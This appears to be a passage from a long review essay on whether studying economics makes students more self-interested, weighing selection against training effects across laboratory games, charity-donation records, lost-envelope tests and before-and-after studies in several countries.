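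The judges' decisions are harder to explain by pessimism, because a judge sees the offer and does not have to predict anything. Economics students overruled only 16% of the offers they themselves considered unfair, while arts and science students overruled about half. Gerlach's explanation is that people are less willing to pay to enforce a norm when they do not expect others to follow it. A simpler explanation is that economics students would rather keep the £2. Gerlach notes that his theory assumes economics students and others are equally motivated to follow norms, and that his experiment did not test this.

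The questionnaire and Gerlach's game both suggest that pessimism explains only part of the gap. The questionnaire suggests that economics students are also more willing to exploit someone who cooperates, while Gerlach found little difference in what the two groups think is fair. Both findings could be true, since people can agree about what is fair but differ in how much they will give up to act fairly.

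### How often researchers find a gap

*University students, economics education, and self-interest* (Miragaya-Casillas, Aguayo-Estremera and Ruiz-Villaverde, 2023) reviews 29 studies that compared students of economics, business or related subjects with other students. The studies used games, questionnaires and records of donations. In 62% of them, the economics and business students were significantly more self-interested, although in some of these the difference appeared only among women or only on some measures.

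The review also gives a figure of 86%, but this includes studies in which the difference was not statistically significant, so 62% is the better summary. Counting significant results is still a crude method, because a small study can easily miss a real difference and a count does not show how large the differences are. The studies that tested students only once had 216 participants on average, and one had just 16.

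It can also be hard to decide what a study found. Gerlach cites a 1998 experiment by Reinhard Selten and Axel Ockenfels as evidence that economics students give less, while the review lists the same experiment as finding no significant difference. The review also counts *Are Economists Rational, or Just Different?* (James, Soroka and Benjafield, 2001) as evidence against a gap. That study tested Canadian students in a bargaining game and a prisoner's dilemma, and its results suggest that psychology students were less selfish than both economics students and students of other subjects. Comparing economics students only with psychology students might therefore have wrongly suggested that economics students were unusually selfish.

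A few results go the other way. In a 2003 experiment by Yung-An Hu and Day-Yang Liu, economics students cooperated more than others in both rounds. Miragaya-Casillas and colleagues rated 72% of the studies as having a high risk of selection bias, meaning the way researchers chose participants could have distorted the comparison. Their ratings did not cover publication bias, which could make the gap look more common than it is because journals tend to prefer studies that find a difference.

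*Attitudes and motivations of Economics students* analyses the choices of 1,701 students in a prisoner's dilemma where they could share or compete. It suggests that students were less likely to share if their attitudes and values resembled those that economic theory assumes, and that what they studied may not have mattered in itself. This does not rule out a training effect. If economics courses make students' attitudes more selfish, and those attitudes make them compete, then comparing students who have the same attitudes will hide the effect of the courses.

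### First-years, older students and students who leave

Several researchers have compared students in different years to find out whether teaching causes the gap. Carter and Irons concluded that it does not. Stand-Up Economist's *Are economists selfish?*, a literature review by the economist Yoram Bauman, quotes them as writing that economists are "already different when they begin their study of economics". A training effect should have made the gap wider among seniors, but for proposers, Miragaya-Casillas and colleagues list a gap of 71 cents in the whole sample and only 18 cents among seniors, which is not statistically significant. They write that the gap among responders persisted for seniors, but the figure in their table has the opposite sign from the one for the whole sample, so this result is hard to interpret.

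Björn Frank and Günther Schulze published a bribery experiment in 2000. According to Bauman, students could take a bribe of up to about $72 for recommending a particular plumber, and one of the 190 students, chosen at random, received the bribe he or she had picked. Economics students were significantly more corrupt than others, and Frank and Schulze also attributed this to selection and not to teaching. With a 1 in 190 chance of being paid, even the largest bribe was worth only about 38 cents on average. The results may therefore reflect which choices students were comfortable with more than what they would do for a guaranteed $72.

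Frank and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the versions of their prisoner's dilemma in which students could not make promises.

| | First two years | Last two years |
|---|---|---|
| Economics majors who defected | 73.7% | 70.0% |
| Other students who defected | 53.7% | 40.2% |
| Gap | 20.0 points | 29.8 points |

The gap between economics majors and other students was wider among older students because the other students defected less in their later years, while economics majors defected about as often as before. Frank and colleagues suggest that economics training may prevent this change. They say the pattern is consistent with a training effect but does not prove one, and that they do not know whether the content of other courses makes students more cooperative.

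The table also supports a selection effect, because the gap was already 20 points in the first two years. Those students had taken some economics, though, so part of the gap may have developed after they began studying it. It is also uncertain whether the gap grew in later years. In the longer version of the paper, the estimated gap is about 15 points for younger students and 29 for older ones, after controlling for sex and the version of the game. The estimate for younger students has a standard error of 14 points, so their true gap could easily have been as large as the older students'.

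Even if the teaching had no effect, the same pattern could appear if more cooperative students left economics. Suppose that 100 students start economics and 74 of them defect, as in the table, and that they become more cooperative with age as fast as other students do, so that only 60 would defect after two years. If 14 of the 40 cooperators then switch to another subject, 60 of the remaining 86 students, or 70%, are defectors. A researcher who compared the two age groups would see little change among economics majors and might wrongly conclude that the teaching had kept them from becoming more cooperative.

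Gerlach notes that because he tested each student only once, he cannot tell whether economics students learned to be pessimistic or chose economics because they already were. In their second 2023 review, *Self-selection or indoctrination in the study of (standard) economics*, Miragaya-Casillas and colleagues report that most researchers consider selection the better-supported explanation, but that the findings remain inconclusive.

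Testing the same students twice is more informative. Frank and colleagues tried this on a small scale in their 1993 paper, surveying students at the start and end of a semester. Even a gap between economics students and others on the first day of university would not prove that teaching had no effect, because some students have already taken economics or business at school. Miragaya-Casillas and colleagues recommend that researchers ask students about these earlier courses.

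## Giving and honesty outside the laboratory

*Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) points out that economics students may play the equilibrium they learned in class during laboratory games without applying it to the rest of their lives. Some researchers have therefore studied how economists and economics students handle money when nobody has told them they are in a game.

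### What professors said they gave

In the same paper as their prisoner's dilemma experiment, Frank and colleagues reported a postal survey that asked 1,245 college professors in 23 disciplines how much they gave to charity in a year. They received 576 usable replies, 75 of them from economists. Among the economists, 9.3% said they gave nothing, compared with 1.1% to 4.2% in the six other groups of disciplines.

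Economists were more than twice as likely as any other group to give nothing, but only seven of the 75 economists (9.3%) did so. If four of them had given a dollar, the rate among economists would have been similar to that of the other groups. Sex probably does not explain the difference, because natural scientists are also mostly men and only about 3% of them gave nothing.

The difference in total giving was small. Economists' median gift was slightly larger than the median for all the professors, but economists also earned more. Frank and colleagues had no data on the professors' incomes, so they estimated them from years of experience and salaries in each discipline at one large private university. They used the non-economists' replies to work out how giving rises with income. According to the longer version of their paper, a non-economist earning $44,000 would give almost $900 a year,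 and one earning $62,000, roughly the median estimate for economists, would give more than $1,400. Economists gave 91% of what their estimated incomes predicted.

Errors in the estimated incomes could explain a 9% shortfall in economists' giving. On these figures, each extra $1,000 of income goes with about $28 more in gifts, so the shortfall would disappear if economists actually earned roughly $4,500 less than Frank and colleagues assumed.

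Economists also reported volunteering slightly more hours than the average professor. People can free-ride on volunteers as easily as on donors, so a general unwillingness to contribute should have reduced volunteering as well as donations.

### Money in lost envelopes

Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) suggest in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* that economists may just be more candid about giving nothing. To avoid relying on what people say, they left envelopes of money in classrooms at George Washington University to see how much of it came back. Each envelope was unsealed, had a stamp, a name and an address on it, and contained ten $1 bills and a note saying the money was repayment of a loan. Over two semesters, they left one envelope in each of 64 advanced classes shortly before the students arrived. Half the classes were in economics and half in other subjects, particularly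 psychology, political science and history.

| | Envelopes left | Returned with the money |
|---|---|---|
| Economics classes | 32 | 18 (56%) |
| Other classes | 32 | 10 (31%) |

One envelope from a non-economics class came back empty, with a false return address in "Bankruptcy City, Mississippi". Yezer and colleagues counted it as not returned.

Yezer and colleagues conclude that economics students are substantially more cooperative than others in real life, but 64 envelopes are too few to support such a broad claim well. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 50 percentage points. Frey and Meier point out that Yezer and colleagues did not know who picked up the envelopes, so they could not adjust for sex or age. Some finders may have come from the next class in the room, although this would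 tend to make the two groups look more alike. Yezer and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate selection from training. For example, advanced economics courses may be harder than others and so attract more conscientious students.

Returning a letter is also not a social dilemma. The finder gives up $10 and the owner gains $10, so their combined total stays the same, and the finder does not have to guess what anyone else will do. The experiment tests honesty towards one named person, and economics students could be honest in this way but still free-ride on a shared fund. The 1993 prisoner's dilemma results fit this possibility, since economics students defected hardly more than other students when they could make promises to their partners.

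Yezer and colleagues also asked students in introductory classes how likely they would be to return a lost envelope containing $100. The average answer was 68%, and it was about the same in economics and other classes. The actual return rates were 56% in economics classes and 31% in the others, so economics students seem to have described themselves more truthfully. If so, surveys will make economists look less generous than they are, relative to other people. But this compares what beginners said about $100 with what more advanced students did with $10.

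### From teaching to expectations to defection

In *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996) accept that field experiments and classroom surveys are ambiguous. They argue that a training effect is still likely, because economics training encourages the view that people are mainly self-interested, people who hold this view expect others to defect, and people who expect others to defect nearly always defect themselves. They therefore think that anyone who insists that economics training does not inhibit cooperation bears a heavy burden of proof.

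Good evidence links expecting defection to defecting, although Marwell and Ames found no sign of this link in their public goods game. In the questionnaire described earlier, non-economics students were 54 percentage points more likely to say they would defect if they were sure the other player would defect than if they were sure the other player would cooperate. But a course is unlikely to move students from one certainty to the other, so how much their beliefs change matters. If students weigh the two possibilities by their probability, each 10-point fall in the expected chance of cooperation raises defection by about 5 points.

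The evidence that teaching changes expectations is weaker. Yezer and colleagues surveyed two introductory economics classes at the beginning and end of a semester. They asked students how likely a business owner was to report that a supplier had charged for too few computers, and how likely a stranger was to return a lost $100.

| Average estimate | Start of semester | End of semester |
|---|---|---|
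| Owner reports the error, class A | 33.4% | 32.1% |
| Owner reports the error, class B | 34.4% | 27.3% |
| Stranger returns $100, class A | 24.5% | 28.8% |
| Stranger returns $100, class B | 23.0% | 24.6% |

Students became more pessimistic about business owners and more optimistic about strangers. Only the largest change in each direction was statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. Even if the largest fall, 7 points, carried over to a prisoner's dilemma, it would raise defection by only about 4 points, though studying economics for several years might have a larger effect.

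Economics courses also teach things that could make students more cooperative. In Yezer and colleagues' experience, most students start the introductory course believing that every market transaction has a winner and a loser, and the course teaches them that both sides can gain. A student who stops seeing other people as opponents may cooperate more. Frank and colleagues' argument is a good reason to look for a training effect, but even if each step is correct, the course as a whole could have no effect on cooperation or even increase it.

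### Dues that depend on honesty

Some professional associations base their dues on the income members report. Members who understate their income pay less than they owe. Richard Beil and David Laband used these dues to compare the honesty of working economists with that of other social scientists.

*The American Political Science Association Dues Structure* (1997) shows Beil and Laband's method most clearly. They asked 500 randomly selected members about their incomes, without mentioning dues, and received 297 usable replies. Only 2% of respondents reported earning less than $30,000, but 25% of the association's members paid the dues for that bracket. Dues ranged from $65 to $125 a year. The association received about 91% of what it would have collected if members had paid according to the incomes in the survey.

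Beil and Laband (1996), in *The American Economic Association Dues Structure*, found that some economists cheated on their dues but that compliance was substantial. *The American Sociological Association dues structure* (1998) found fairly high noncompliance among sociologists in the top bracket. Laband and Beil (1999), in *Are Economists More Selfish Than Other 'Social' Scientists?*, concluded that economists were significantly more honest than political scientists and especially sociologists. The economist Eric Rasmusen summarised their figures in a 2004 blog post.

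| | Economists | Political scientists | Sociologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dues lost through underpayment | 7% | 9% | 22% |
| Members earning over $50,000 who underpaid | 33% | 26% | 50% |

Economists rank best on the first measure and political scientists on the second. The amount lost also depends on how much each association charges in each bracket. According to Frey and Meier, Laband and Beil themselves believe the professions do not differ significantly after accounting for how much members could save by cheating.

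Some of the apparent cheating may be innocent. Beil and Laband acknowledge that academics may base their dues on salary alone but report their total income in a survey, which would make a profession with a lot of outside earnings look less honest than it is. The dues records give little reason to think economists are less honest than the other two professions, but they cannot show whether studying economics changed anyone.

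### Donations at the University of Zurich

Frey and Meier had much better data for separating selection from training. Every semester, students at the University of Zurich received a registration letter with boxes they could tick to give to two funds. They could give 7 Swiss francs (about $4.20) to a fund that offered cheap loans to needy students, 5 francs (about $3) to one that supported foreign students, or both. Frey and Meier's records cover 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students over five semesters from 1998 to 2001. The table gives the share of decisions in which students gave to at least one fund.

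| | Economics and business students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| First decision, before any lectures | 68.0% | 72.8% |
| Basic stage, about two years (includes the first decision) | 67.2% | 71.1% |
| Main stage | 56.1% | 69.9% |
| Doctoral students | 61.3% | 60.6% |

The gap of almost 5 points before the first lecture is the main evidence for selection. Economics at school does not explain the gap, because the results did not change when Frey and Meier left out students from high schools with an economics orientation. Those students were about 4 points less likely to give, which could be due to selection or training.

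The much wider gap in the main stage is hard to attribute to training, because Zurich students choose at that point between political economics (called economics at American universities) and business economics (business administration), and the two groups already differed before they separated. In the basic stage, 73% of future political economists gave, slightly more than students in other subjects, compared with 61% of future business students. In the main stage, 66.0% of political economists gave, compared with 54.2% of business students, who were far more numerous. Frey and Meier argue that a training effect should be strongest among political economists, who study the most economic theory. After they adjusted for age, sex and other characteristics, entering the main stage had no significant extra effect on political economists, while business students became almost 8 percentage points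 less likely to give, relative to students outside economics.

The unadjusted figures are less reassuring about political economics. Both groups gave about 7 points less in the main stage than in the basic stage, while students outside economics gave about 1 point less. However, the students at each stage are not exactly the same people, and many fail the exam between the two stages.

Frey and Meier dealt with this by comparing each student's decisions over time, which removes fixed differences between people, such as a generous character. It also excludes students who always gave or never gave, leaving 7,129 who changed their decision at least once. Among them, an additional semester of economics had no statistically significant effect.

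That estimate is not very precise. Frey and Meier's central estimate implies that a student who would have a 50% chance of giving after eight semesters of another subject would have about a 45% chance after eight semesters of economics. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 57%. The records therefore provide no evidence of a training effect, but they do not rule out a moderate one.

Students whose subject teaches no theory of self-interest can show the same decline. When they entered the main stage of their studies, veterinary students became 8.0 percentage points less likely to give, relative to arts students, and business students became 7.5 points less likely. The self-interest model probably didn't cause the decline among veterinary students, but researchers who compared business students only with arts students could easily have blamed the teaching.

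The decisions were real, and students had no reason to think anyone was studying them. But the sums were small, about the price of a coffee or two, so the records provide little evidence about larger sacrifices. The records also lacked information about income and political views, which Frey and Meier collected in an anonymous online survey that 18% of students answered. In the 2,321 usable replies, students with more money were more likely to give, as were students further to the left and those who thought the funds necessary and effective. Economics students tended to be further to the right and more critical of the funds.

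When Frey and Meier adjusted for all these differences, economics students in the basic stage were about 11 percentage points more likely to say they gave than comparable students in other subjects. Political and practical doubts about the funds could therefore explain their lower giving. But a student who does not want to pay may also decide that the fund is unnecessary, in which case adjusting for that opinion hides some of the selfishness. The self-reports probably also overstate giving, since 73% of respondents said they gave, while only 68% of decisions in the university's records were to give.

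The selection effect at Zurich came almost entirely from business students, so it may reflect interest in a business career more than interest in economic theory. *(Why) do selfish people self-select in economics?* argues that self-selection by selfish people does not satisfactorily explain the gap in laboratory experiments, and suggests alternatives. The cause of the first-day difference at Zurich is still unresolved.

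### Donations at the University of Washington

In *Selection or indoctrination*, Bauman and Rose (2011) applied Frey and Meier's approach to the University of Washington. When students registered online each quarter, the university asked whether they wanted to give $3 to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 to Affordable Tuition Now (ATN), which lobbied for reasonable tuition fees and better financial aid. Bauman and Rose knew what 8,743 students had given, what they majored in and when they had taken economics courses. Overcoming Bias' *On School's Function* quotes the giving rates from Bauman's *New York Times* article.

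| Share who gave in a given quarter | Economics majors | Other arts and sciences majors |
|---|---|---|
| WashPIRG | about 5% | 8% |
| ATN | 10% | almost 15% |

Bauman and Rose found a selection effect but no training effect among economics majors, who were less likely to give than other students. They did find a training effect among non-majors, who became less likely to give after taking an economics course.

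Guptara (2011) reports that an introductory microeconomics course reduced non-majors' likelihood of giving by 2 percent and an intermediate course by 3.7 to 7.9 percent. If these are percentage points, the intermediate course had a large effect, because fewer than 15 percent of students gave to either group. If they are percentages of the original rate, the largest effect would be only about one percentage point.

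Bauman suggested that non-majors suffered a "loss of innocence" when they encountered certain economic ideas or economics teachers. If students who choose economics have already lost that innocence, this could explain why majors did not change. Majors also gave less to begin with, so their giving could not fall as far.

Critics doubted that the donations measured generosity. The blog Offsetting Behaviour raised this doubt about both groups, and the economist Steven Landsburg objected in *Alas, Poor Yoram* (The Big Questions, 2011) that refusing to fund left-wing groups is not selfish. A student who thinks a group does harm is not free-riding by keeping the $3.

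On his site, Stand-Up Economist, Bauman replied in *Discuss my NY Times op-ed here* that a purely self-interested student would give nothing, whatever the groups were worth. That is true, but students who give nothing may have other reasons. His better argument is that he and Rose compared students before and after they took economics, so political views that students already held cannot explain the change. The course could still have changed their views, as Bauman and Rose concede in their paper, where they write that training might reduce gifts to WashPIRG because students become "more educated", not more selfish. They consider ATN a clearer case of a public good because it sought money for students from outside the student body. But a student might also learn enough economics to doubt that ATN's lobbying would lower tuition.

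Comparing the same students before and after a course controls for traits that stay the same, such as sex or family background, but not for things that change at about the same time as the course. Students choose when to take microeconomics, and one who enrols because she has just decided on a career in business may already have become less inclined to give by the time the course starts.

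## Studies that follow the same students over time

Testing the same students twice removes fixed differences between them, but students also change for reasons unrelated to their courses. Eckel, Sinha and Wilson (2023), in *The evolution of preferences and charitable giving*, followed one cohort for five years, from before enrollment until a year after graduation, and found that altruism declined over the university years. A researcher who followed only economics students and saw a similar decline might wrongly attribute it to their economics courses.

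### Comparing changes

Difference-in-differences studies get around this problem by measuring a taught group and an untaught group before and after the course, then comparing how much each has changed. In this invented example, economics and biology students each get $10 at the start of a semester and another $10 at the end, and decide each time how much to give to charity.

| Average gift (invented figures) | Start | End | Change |
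|---|---|---|---|
| Economics students | $4.00 | $3.20 | −$0.80 |
| Biology students | $5.00 | $4.60 | −$0.40 |

At the end of the semester, economics students give $1.40 less than biology students, but they already gave $1.00 less at the start, before the course could have had any effect. Over the semester, gifts fell by 80 cents among economics students and by 40 cents among biology students, who took no economics. The estimated effect of the course is the difference between the two changes, −$0.80 − (−$0.40) = −$0.40.

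The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had taken economics, which researchers can never observe directly. If the economics students would have become 80 cents less generous without the course, its true effect would be zero. Measuring both groups twice before the course would help show whether they were already diverging.

The estimate can also depend on whether "alike" means that the two groups' gifts would have fallen by the same amount or by the same percentage without the course. The biology students' gifts fell by 40 cents, or 8%. If the economics students' gifts would also have fallen by 8% without the course, a drop of only 32 cents, the estimated effect of the course would be 48 cents.

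### One semester at Cornell

Frank and colleagues (1993) surveyed two introductory microeconomics classes and an astronomy class at Cornell University in the first and last weeks of the autumn semester. Students estimated how likely they were to act honestly, and how likely someone else was, when faced with a supplier's billing error or a lost envelope with $100 in it. Yezer and colleagues later used the same two situations.

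The lecturer in class A did research on game theory and heavily emphasised the prisoner's dilemma. The lecturer in class B, a specialist in the economic development of Maoist China, emphasised the dilemma less but assigned a mainstream textbook. In the longer version of the paper, Frank and colleagues report that class A had 48 students, class B had 115 and the astronomy class had 30. They also report that answers became more cynical in class A but not in class B, and slightly less cynical in the astronomy class.

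The published article reports only the share of students whose answers became less honest, and on this measure class B falls between the other two classes. Both descriptions can be right if roughly as many students in class B shifted toward honest answers as away from them.

The pattern is suggestive because Frank and colleagues predicted a larger change in class A than in class B. The two economics classes also gave almost the same average answers in September, so class A does not seem to have attracted students who were more cynical.

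But the evidence is weak. Frank and colleagues recorded only the direction of each change, so a student who went from 60% to 59% counted the same as one who went from 60% to zero. They reported no significance tests for the survey, and the classes were small. If every student had a 30% chance of giving less honest answers at the end of a semester, whatever they studied, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 10 percentage points between classes of 48 and 30 about a third of the time. The gap would have to be at least about 21 points to be statistically significant.

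Each class also had a single lecturer, so something else about the lecturer in class A could have caused the change. The questions were hypothetical, and Conversable Economist's *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024) notes that a course might make students more willing to admit to selfish motives without changing what they do. This could explain a change in what students said about themselves, but not in what they expected of others.

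### The same situations in Poland

In *Side Effects May Include Selfishness?* (2025), Dzionek-Kozłowska, Malaczewska and colleagues presented 530 students at a public university in Poland with slightly updated versions of the same two situations and four new ones. They surveyed each student only once, at the start of the second year, to keep the answers completely anonymous. By then the economics students had taken 140 hours of economics, management students 60, law students 45 and sociology students 28. The biology, journalism and mathematics programmes had included none.

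One of the new situations involved free-riding. Ticket inspectors on public transport are on strike for the day, and passengers know that nobody will check whether they have paid.

| Average estimated chance of honest behaviour | Economics students | All students |
|---|---|---|
| A business owner reports receiving an extra phone | 51.6% | 46.8% |
| The student would report it | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| A passer-by returns a wallet with money in it | 51.4% | 50.1% |
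| The student would return it | 87.6% | 86.1% |
| Other passengers pay during the strike | 36.0% | 32.5% |
| The student would pay | 35.5% | 32.2% |

Economics students were no more cynical than the rest on any of these questions. Across all six situations, students in programmes with more hours of economics gave slightly more honest answers. All twelve correlations were positive, but only three were statistically significant, and the largest was 0.16. Those three may be partly due to chance, because every student in a programme had the same number of required hours, which makes the analysis closer to a comparison of seven programmes than of 530 independent people.

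Dzionek-Kozłowska and colleagues call their result a refutation in their subtitle, but that is too strong for a survey that measured students only once. If the economics students were unusually honest when they arrived, the course could have made them less honest and still left them as honest as everyone else. The result does make it harder to believe that a year of mainstream economics has a large effect on these answers.

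A survey at Kyoto University gave a more mixed result. According to Dzionek-Kozłowska and colleagues, Iida and Oda found in 2011 that economics students were more willing than others to admit they would act dishonestly, but did not expect more dishonesty from other people. The students had just played a prisoner's dilemma, which may have led some of them to think strategically.

### Four microeconomics courses in Massachusetts

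Girardi and colleagues had students play games for real money at the start and end of a semester. They used difference-in-differences to compare students in four intermediate microeconomics courses at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with students in a nutrition course. Girardi reports that 207 of the 295 enrolled students took part both times.

The four courses differed in how much they relied on the self-interest model. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (2023) quotes the published article's description of them. Two were conventional, and a third covered strategic interaction, incomplete contracts, behavioural experiments and models of social preferences. The fourth was an online course that added social preferences to conventional material. All four had the same prerequisites and the same description in the enrolment system, so students could not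 easily choose a course based on its content.

Students played a trust game and a dictator game in which the recipients were charities. They also guessed how other players would behave, and could earn money for guessing well. Girardi and colleagues could therefore look separately at generosity, at willingness to return a favour and at beliefs about other people. In a 2019 presentation, Girardi and colleagues give the equation they estimated:

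*y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + γPostₜ + βEconᵢPostₜ + *u*ᵢₜ

*y* is student *i*'s score at time *t*, and α is that student's starting level, which accounts for everything about the student that does not change. Post is 0 at the start of the semester and 1 at the end, so γ is the change among nutrition students. Econ is 1 for economics students and 0 for nutrition students, so β is the extra change among economics students. *u* covers everything else that affects the score. In the invented example, γ and β would both be −40 cents.

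They found no discernible effect on self-interest or on beliefs about other people's self-interest, whatever the course taught. They describe the estimated effects on altruism and reciprocity as "close to zero". At the start of the semester, economics students were somewhat less generous than nutrition students but more inclined to return a favour, although both differences were small and imprecisely estimated.

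An estimate close to zero is strong evidence against an effect only if it is precise. The sample in the 2019 presentation was 202 students, with 156 in economics and 46 in the comparison group. If students' scores at the start and end of the semester had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of β would be about 0.17 standard deviations of individual students' scores. An estimate of exactly zero would then be compatible with an effect of up to a third of a standard deviation in either direction. Comparisons between the four economics courses are even less precise, because each course had only part of the sample.

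The only sign of an effect was on a question about immigration. Economics students became less opposed to the statement that immigration should be prohibited unless immigrants can be shown to improve current residents' quality of life. The estimate was 0.33 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.13, so the effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.58. After correcting for the number of questions they tested, Girardi and colleagues got a p-value of 0.09, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

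*Sex, Drugs and Economics* objects that Amherst's economics department is well known for departing from the mainstream. The department may attract students who are hard to sway towards selfishness, and its lecturers may teach even a conventional textbook in an unconventional way. The objection limits how far the result applies elsewhere but does not explain why courses with such different content had similar results.

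Girardi and colleagues acknowledge that the main effect of economics might come from introductory courses. If it does, students who had already taken one would have changed before the first survey, and the change would look like part of the selection effect. There is some reason to doubt that introductory courses matter most, because donations by non-majors at the University of Washington fell more after the intermediate course than after the introductory one.

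### A Swedish degree in business and economics

Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?*, reached the opposite conclusion with a much larger sample. They followed more than 900 Swedish students from three successive intakes of a bachelor's programme in business and economics. Over time, these students became less prosocial (less inclined to help or benefit others) than a comparison group of similar students.

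Younger students' values changed significantly more. This could help explain why Girardi and colleagues found no effect, since students in an intermediate course are usually past their first year. It also fits the idea that values are easier to change when people have just left home. If so, the age at which students take economics might matter as much as how much they take.

The change also differed between majors such as accounting, finance and economics. If learning the self-interest model causes the change, the change should be largest in the majors where students study it most. But students choose their majors, so a difference between majors is weaker evidence about the effect of teaching than the difference between the whole programme and the comparison group.

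Sundemo and Löfgren measured prosocial values, which are not the same as behaviour. They found that students with more prosocial values were also more generous. They measured generosity by real-money donations to charities in a dictator game, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Isolating Nature from Nurture* (Sundemo and Löfgren, 2022). The link makes it more likely that the measured values are related to behaviour, but it comes from comparing different students, so it does not show that a student whose values become less prosocial will give less.

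An earlier study in Latvia suggests that the breadth of a degree may matter. According to CoBS Insights' *Educational Diversity and Business Schools* (2017), Girts Racko, Brendan Burchell and a colleague surveyed economics undergraduates at three leading universities at the start of their first year and again two years later. ESSEC Knowledge's *Does going to business school turn you more selfish?* reports that students who took a broad range of classes and mixed with students and professors from other subjects did not become more self-interested or power-driven. The researchers think this is because those students encountered a wider range of views. But broad and narrow programmes may also differ in other ways, such as their teaching methods and the students they attract.

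In *Are Business Students More Self-Interested Than Law Students?*, Miragaya-Casillas, Aguayo-Estremera and Ruiz-Villaverde (2025) followed business and law students over time using a new questionnaire about self-interest and concern for others. They found no evidence that studying microeconomics had an effect, and attribute the differences between the two groups mainly to selection.

### First-term and final-term students in Berlin

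*Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?* (Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler, 2025), a working paper from the University of Hagen, reports evidence of both selection and training. It uses data from 2010 on 218 students of business administration or social work in Berlin. About half were in the first week of their degree, and the others had studied for at least two and a half years. The study compared these two groups and did not follow the same students over time.

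All six games were versions of the dictator game, so students did not have to predict what anyone else would do. In the first, they divided €10 with a stranger. In the second, they had €7 and the stranger had €3, and they could give money or take it. In the other four, a first player had €15 and gave the student €5, €8, €10 or €12 of it, and the student decided how much of that to pass on to a third person.

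For each subject, the table shows the share final-term students gave minus the share first-term students gave, in percentage points. Petersen and colleagues adjusted these estimates for age and sex. The last column subtracts the social work figure from the business figure, as in difference-in-differences.

| | Business | Social work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide €10 | −7.0 | −1.8 | −5.2 |
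| Give or take | −6.9 | +5.5 | −12.4 |
| First player passed on €5 | −12.2 | +0.4 | −12.6 |
| First player passed on €8 | −7.4 | −1.1 | −6.3 |
| First player passed on €10 | −4.9 | +0.4 | −5.3 |
| First player passed on €12 | −2.3 | +1.0 | −3.3 |

Final-term business students gave less than first-term ones in every game. The gap was widest when the first player had kept €10 and passed on only €5. In that game, first-term business students gave almost as large a share as first-term social work students, while final-term business students gave 15 points less. Petersen and colleagues suggest that training makes students more willing to follow a selfish example. If so, business courses may change what students consider acceptable more than how much they care about others.

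First-term business students also gave 3 to 11 points less than first-term social work students, depending on the game. Petersen and colleagues conclude that selection and training contribute about equally to the behaviour of final-term business students.

Petersen and colleagues' estimates are less certain than they look. Some of the standard errors are below 1 percentage point, which is implausibly small for groups of about 50 students. If individual gifts typically differ from the average by 20 points, comparing 60 first-term with 54 final-term business students gives a standard error of nearly 4 points. The true difference could then be about 7 points larger or smaller than the estimate, and only the 12-point gap would be clearly different from zero. To calculate the standard errors, the researchers grouped students by where they were recruited and whether they answered online or on paper.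 This produces only a handful of groups, and standard errors based on so few groups are often too small.

Social work is also an extreme comparison. Social work students already gave close to half when they started, so they had little room to become more generous. Some may have felt that their future profession required them to share equally. Interviewers later asked groups of final-term students to explain their choices. One group of social work students joked that they were good social workers "because we are fair", while a business student said there was no real incentive to share if you had the money. The interviews were not anonymous, so students may have given the answers they thought suited their subject.

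### Why the results conflict

The length of the teaching could explain some of the disagreement. Girardi and colleagues studied a single course, while the business students in Berlin had studied for at least five terms. A fall of 7 points over five terms is 1.4 points a term, and a single course is only part of a term's work. If a standard deviation is 20 points, Girardi and colleagues could have missed an effect of nearly 7 points. A course might have an effect too small for them to detect that still adds up over a degree, so the two results are compatible.

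But more teaching does not always come with a larger effect. Frey and Meier followed donations at Zurich over several semesters and found no significant effect, while Frank and colleagues reported a change after one semester. Girardi and colleagues suggest that the effects of brief exposure to economics in experiments might wear off, in which case they would not add up over a degree.

Some studies measured behaviour in games and others measured stated values, but this does not fully explain why their results differ. In Sweden, students' values became less prosocial, while in Massachusetts, students' behaviour in games did not change, which might suggest that studying economics changes what people say and not what they do. In Berlin, however, final-term business students behaved more selfishly than first-term ones, but Petersen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two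 groups on standard questionnaires about broad values.

The choice of comparison group may matter more. Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of studying economics instead of another subject, and the other subject may change students too. In the Polish survey, law and journalism students expected significantly less honesty from other people than economics students did in one situation, about taking office supplies. Nobody knows whether their training caused this. If studying law makes people more cynical, comparing business students with law students would hide a similar effect of studying business. Veterinary students at Zurich also became less likely to give, so a comparison with them would have made business studies look harmless.

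Generous students may have left the business programme before the final term, so dropout could explain part of the Berlin result, but probably not all of it. The estimates imply that first-term business students give roughly 35% of the €10 and final-term students roughly 28%. If a quarter of the students left and the rest did not change, those who left would have had to give 56% on average, which is more than an equal split. If 40% left, they would have had to give about 45%, which is high but possible.

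Petersen and colleagues offer a different argument against dropout as the explanation. They say that if more selfish students were the ones who stayed, final-term students should also have more selfish values, and the questionnaires show no clear sign of this. But they also argue that training changed behaviour in the games without changing broad values. If behaviour can change without values changing, students who stay could also differ from students who leave in their behaviour but not in their values.

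Studies that test the same people twice avoid this problem, but they lose students who do not answer the second survey. If students who become more selfish are less willing to fill in another questionnaire, researchers will underestimate the change. This matters more over a whole degree than over one semester, because people have more time to drop out of the study.

The studies also differ in what they test. Sundemo and Löfgren followed students in business and economics, and the Berlin students were in business administration. Both groups would have learned about marketing or accounting as well as markets and incentives, and spent years among people preparing for careers in business. Girardi and colleagues came closer to isolating economic theory and found no effect. At Zurich, giving fell more among business students than among political economists, who study more theory. If a business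 degree makes students less prosocial, the self-interest model may be only a small part of the reason.

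## Experiments that assign economics lessons or cues at random

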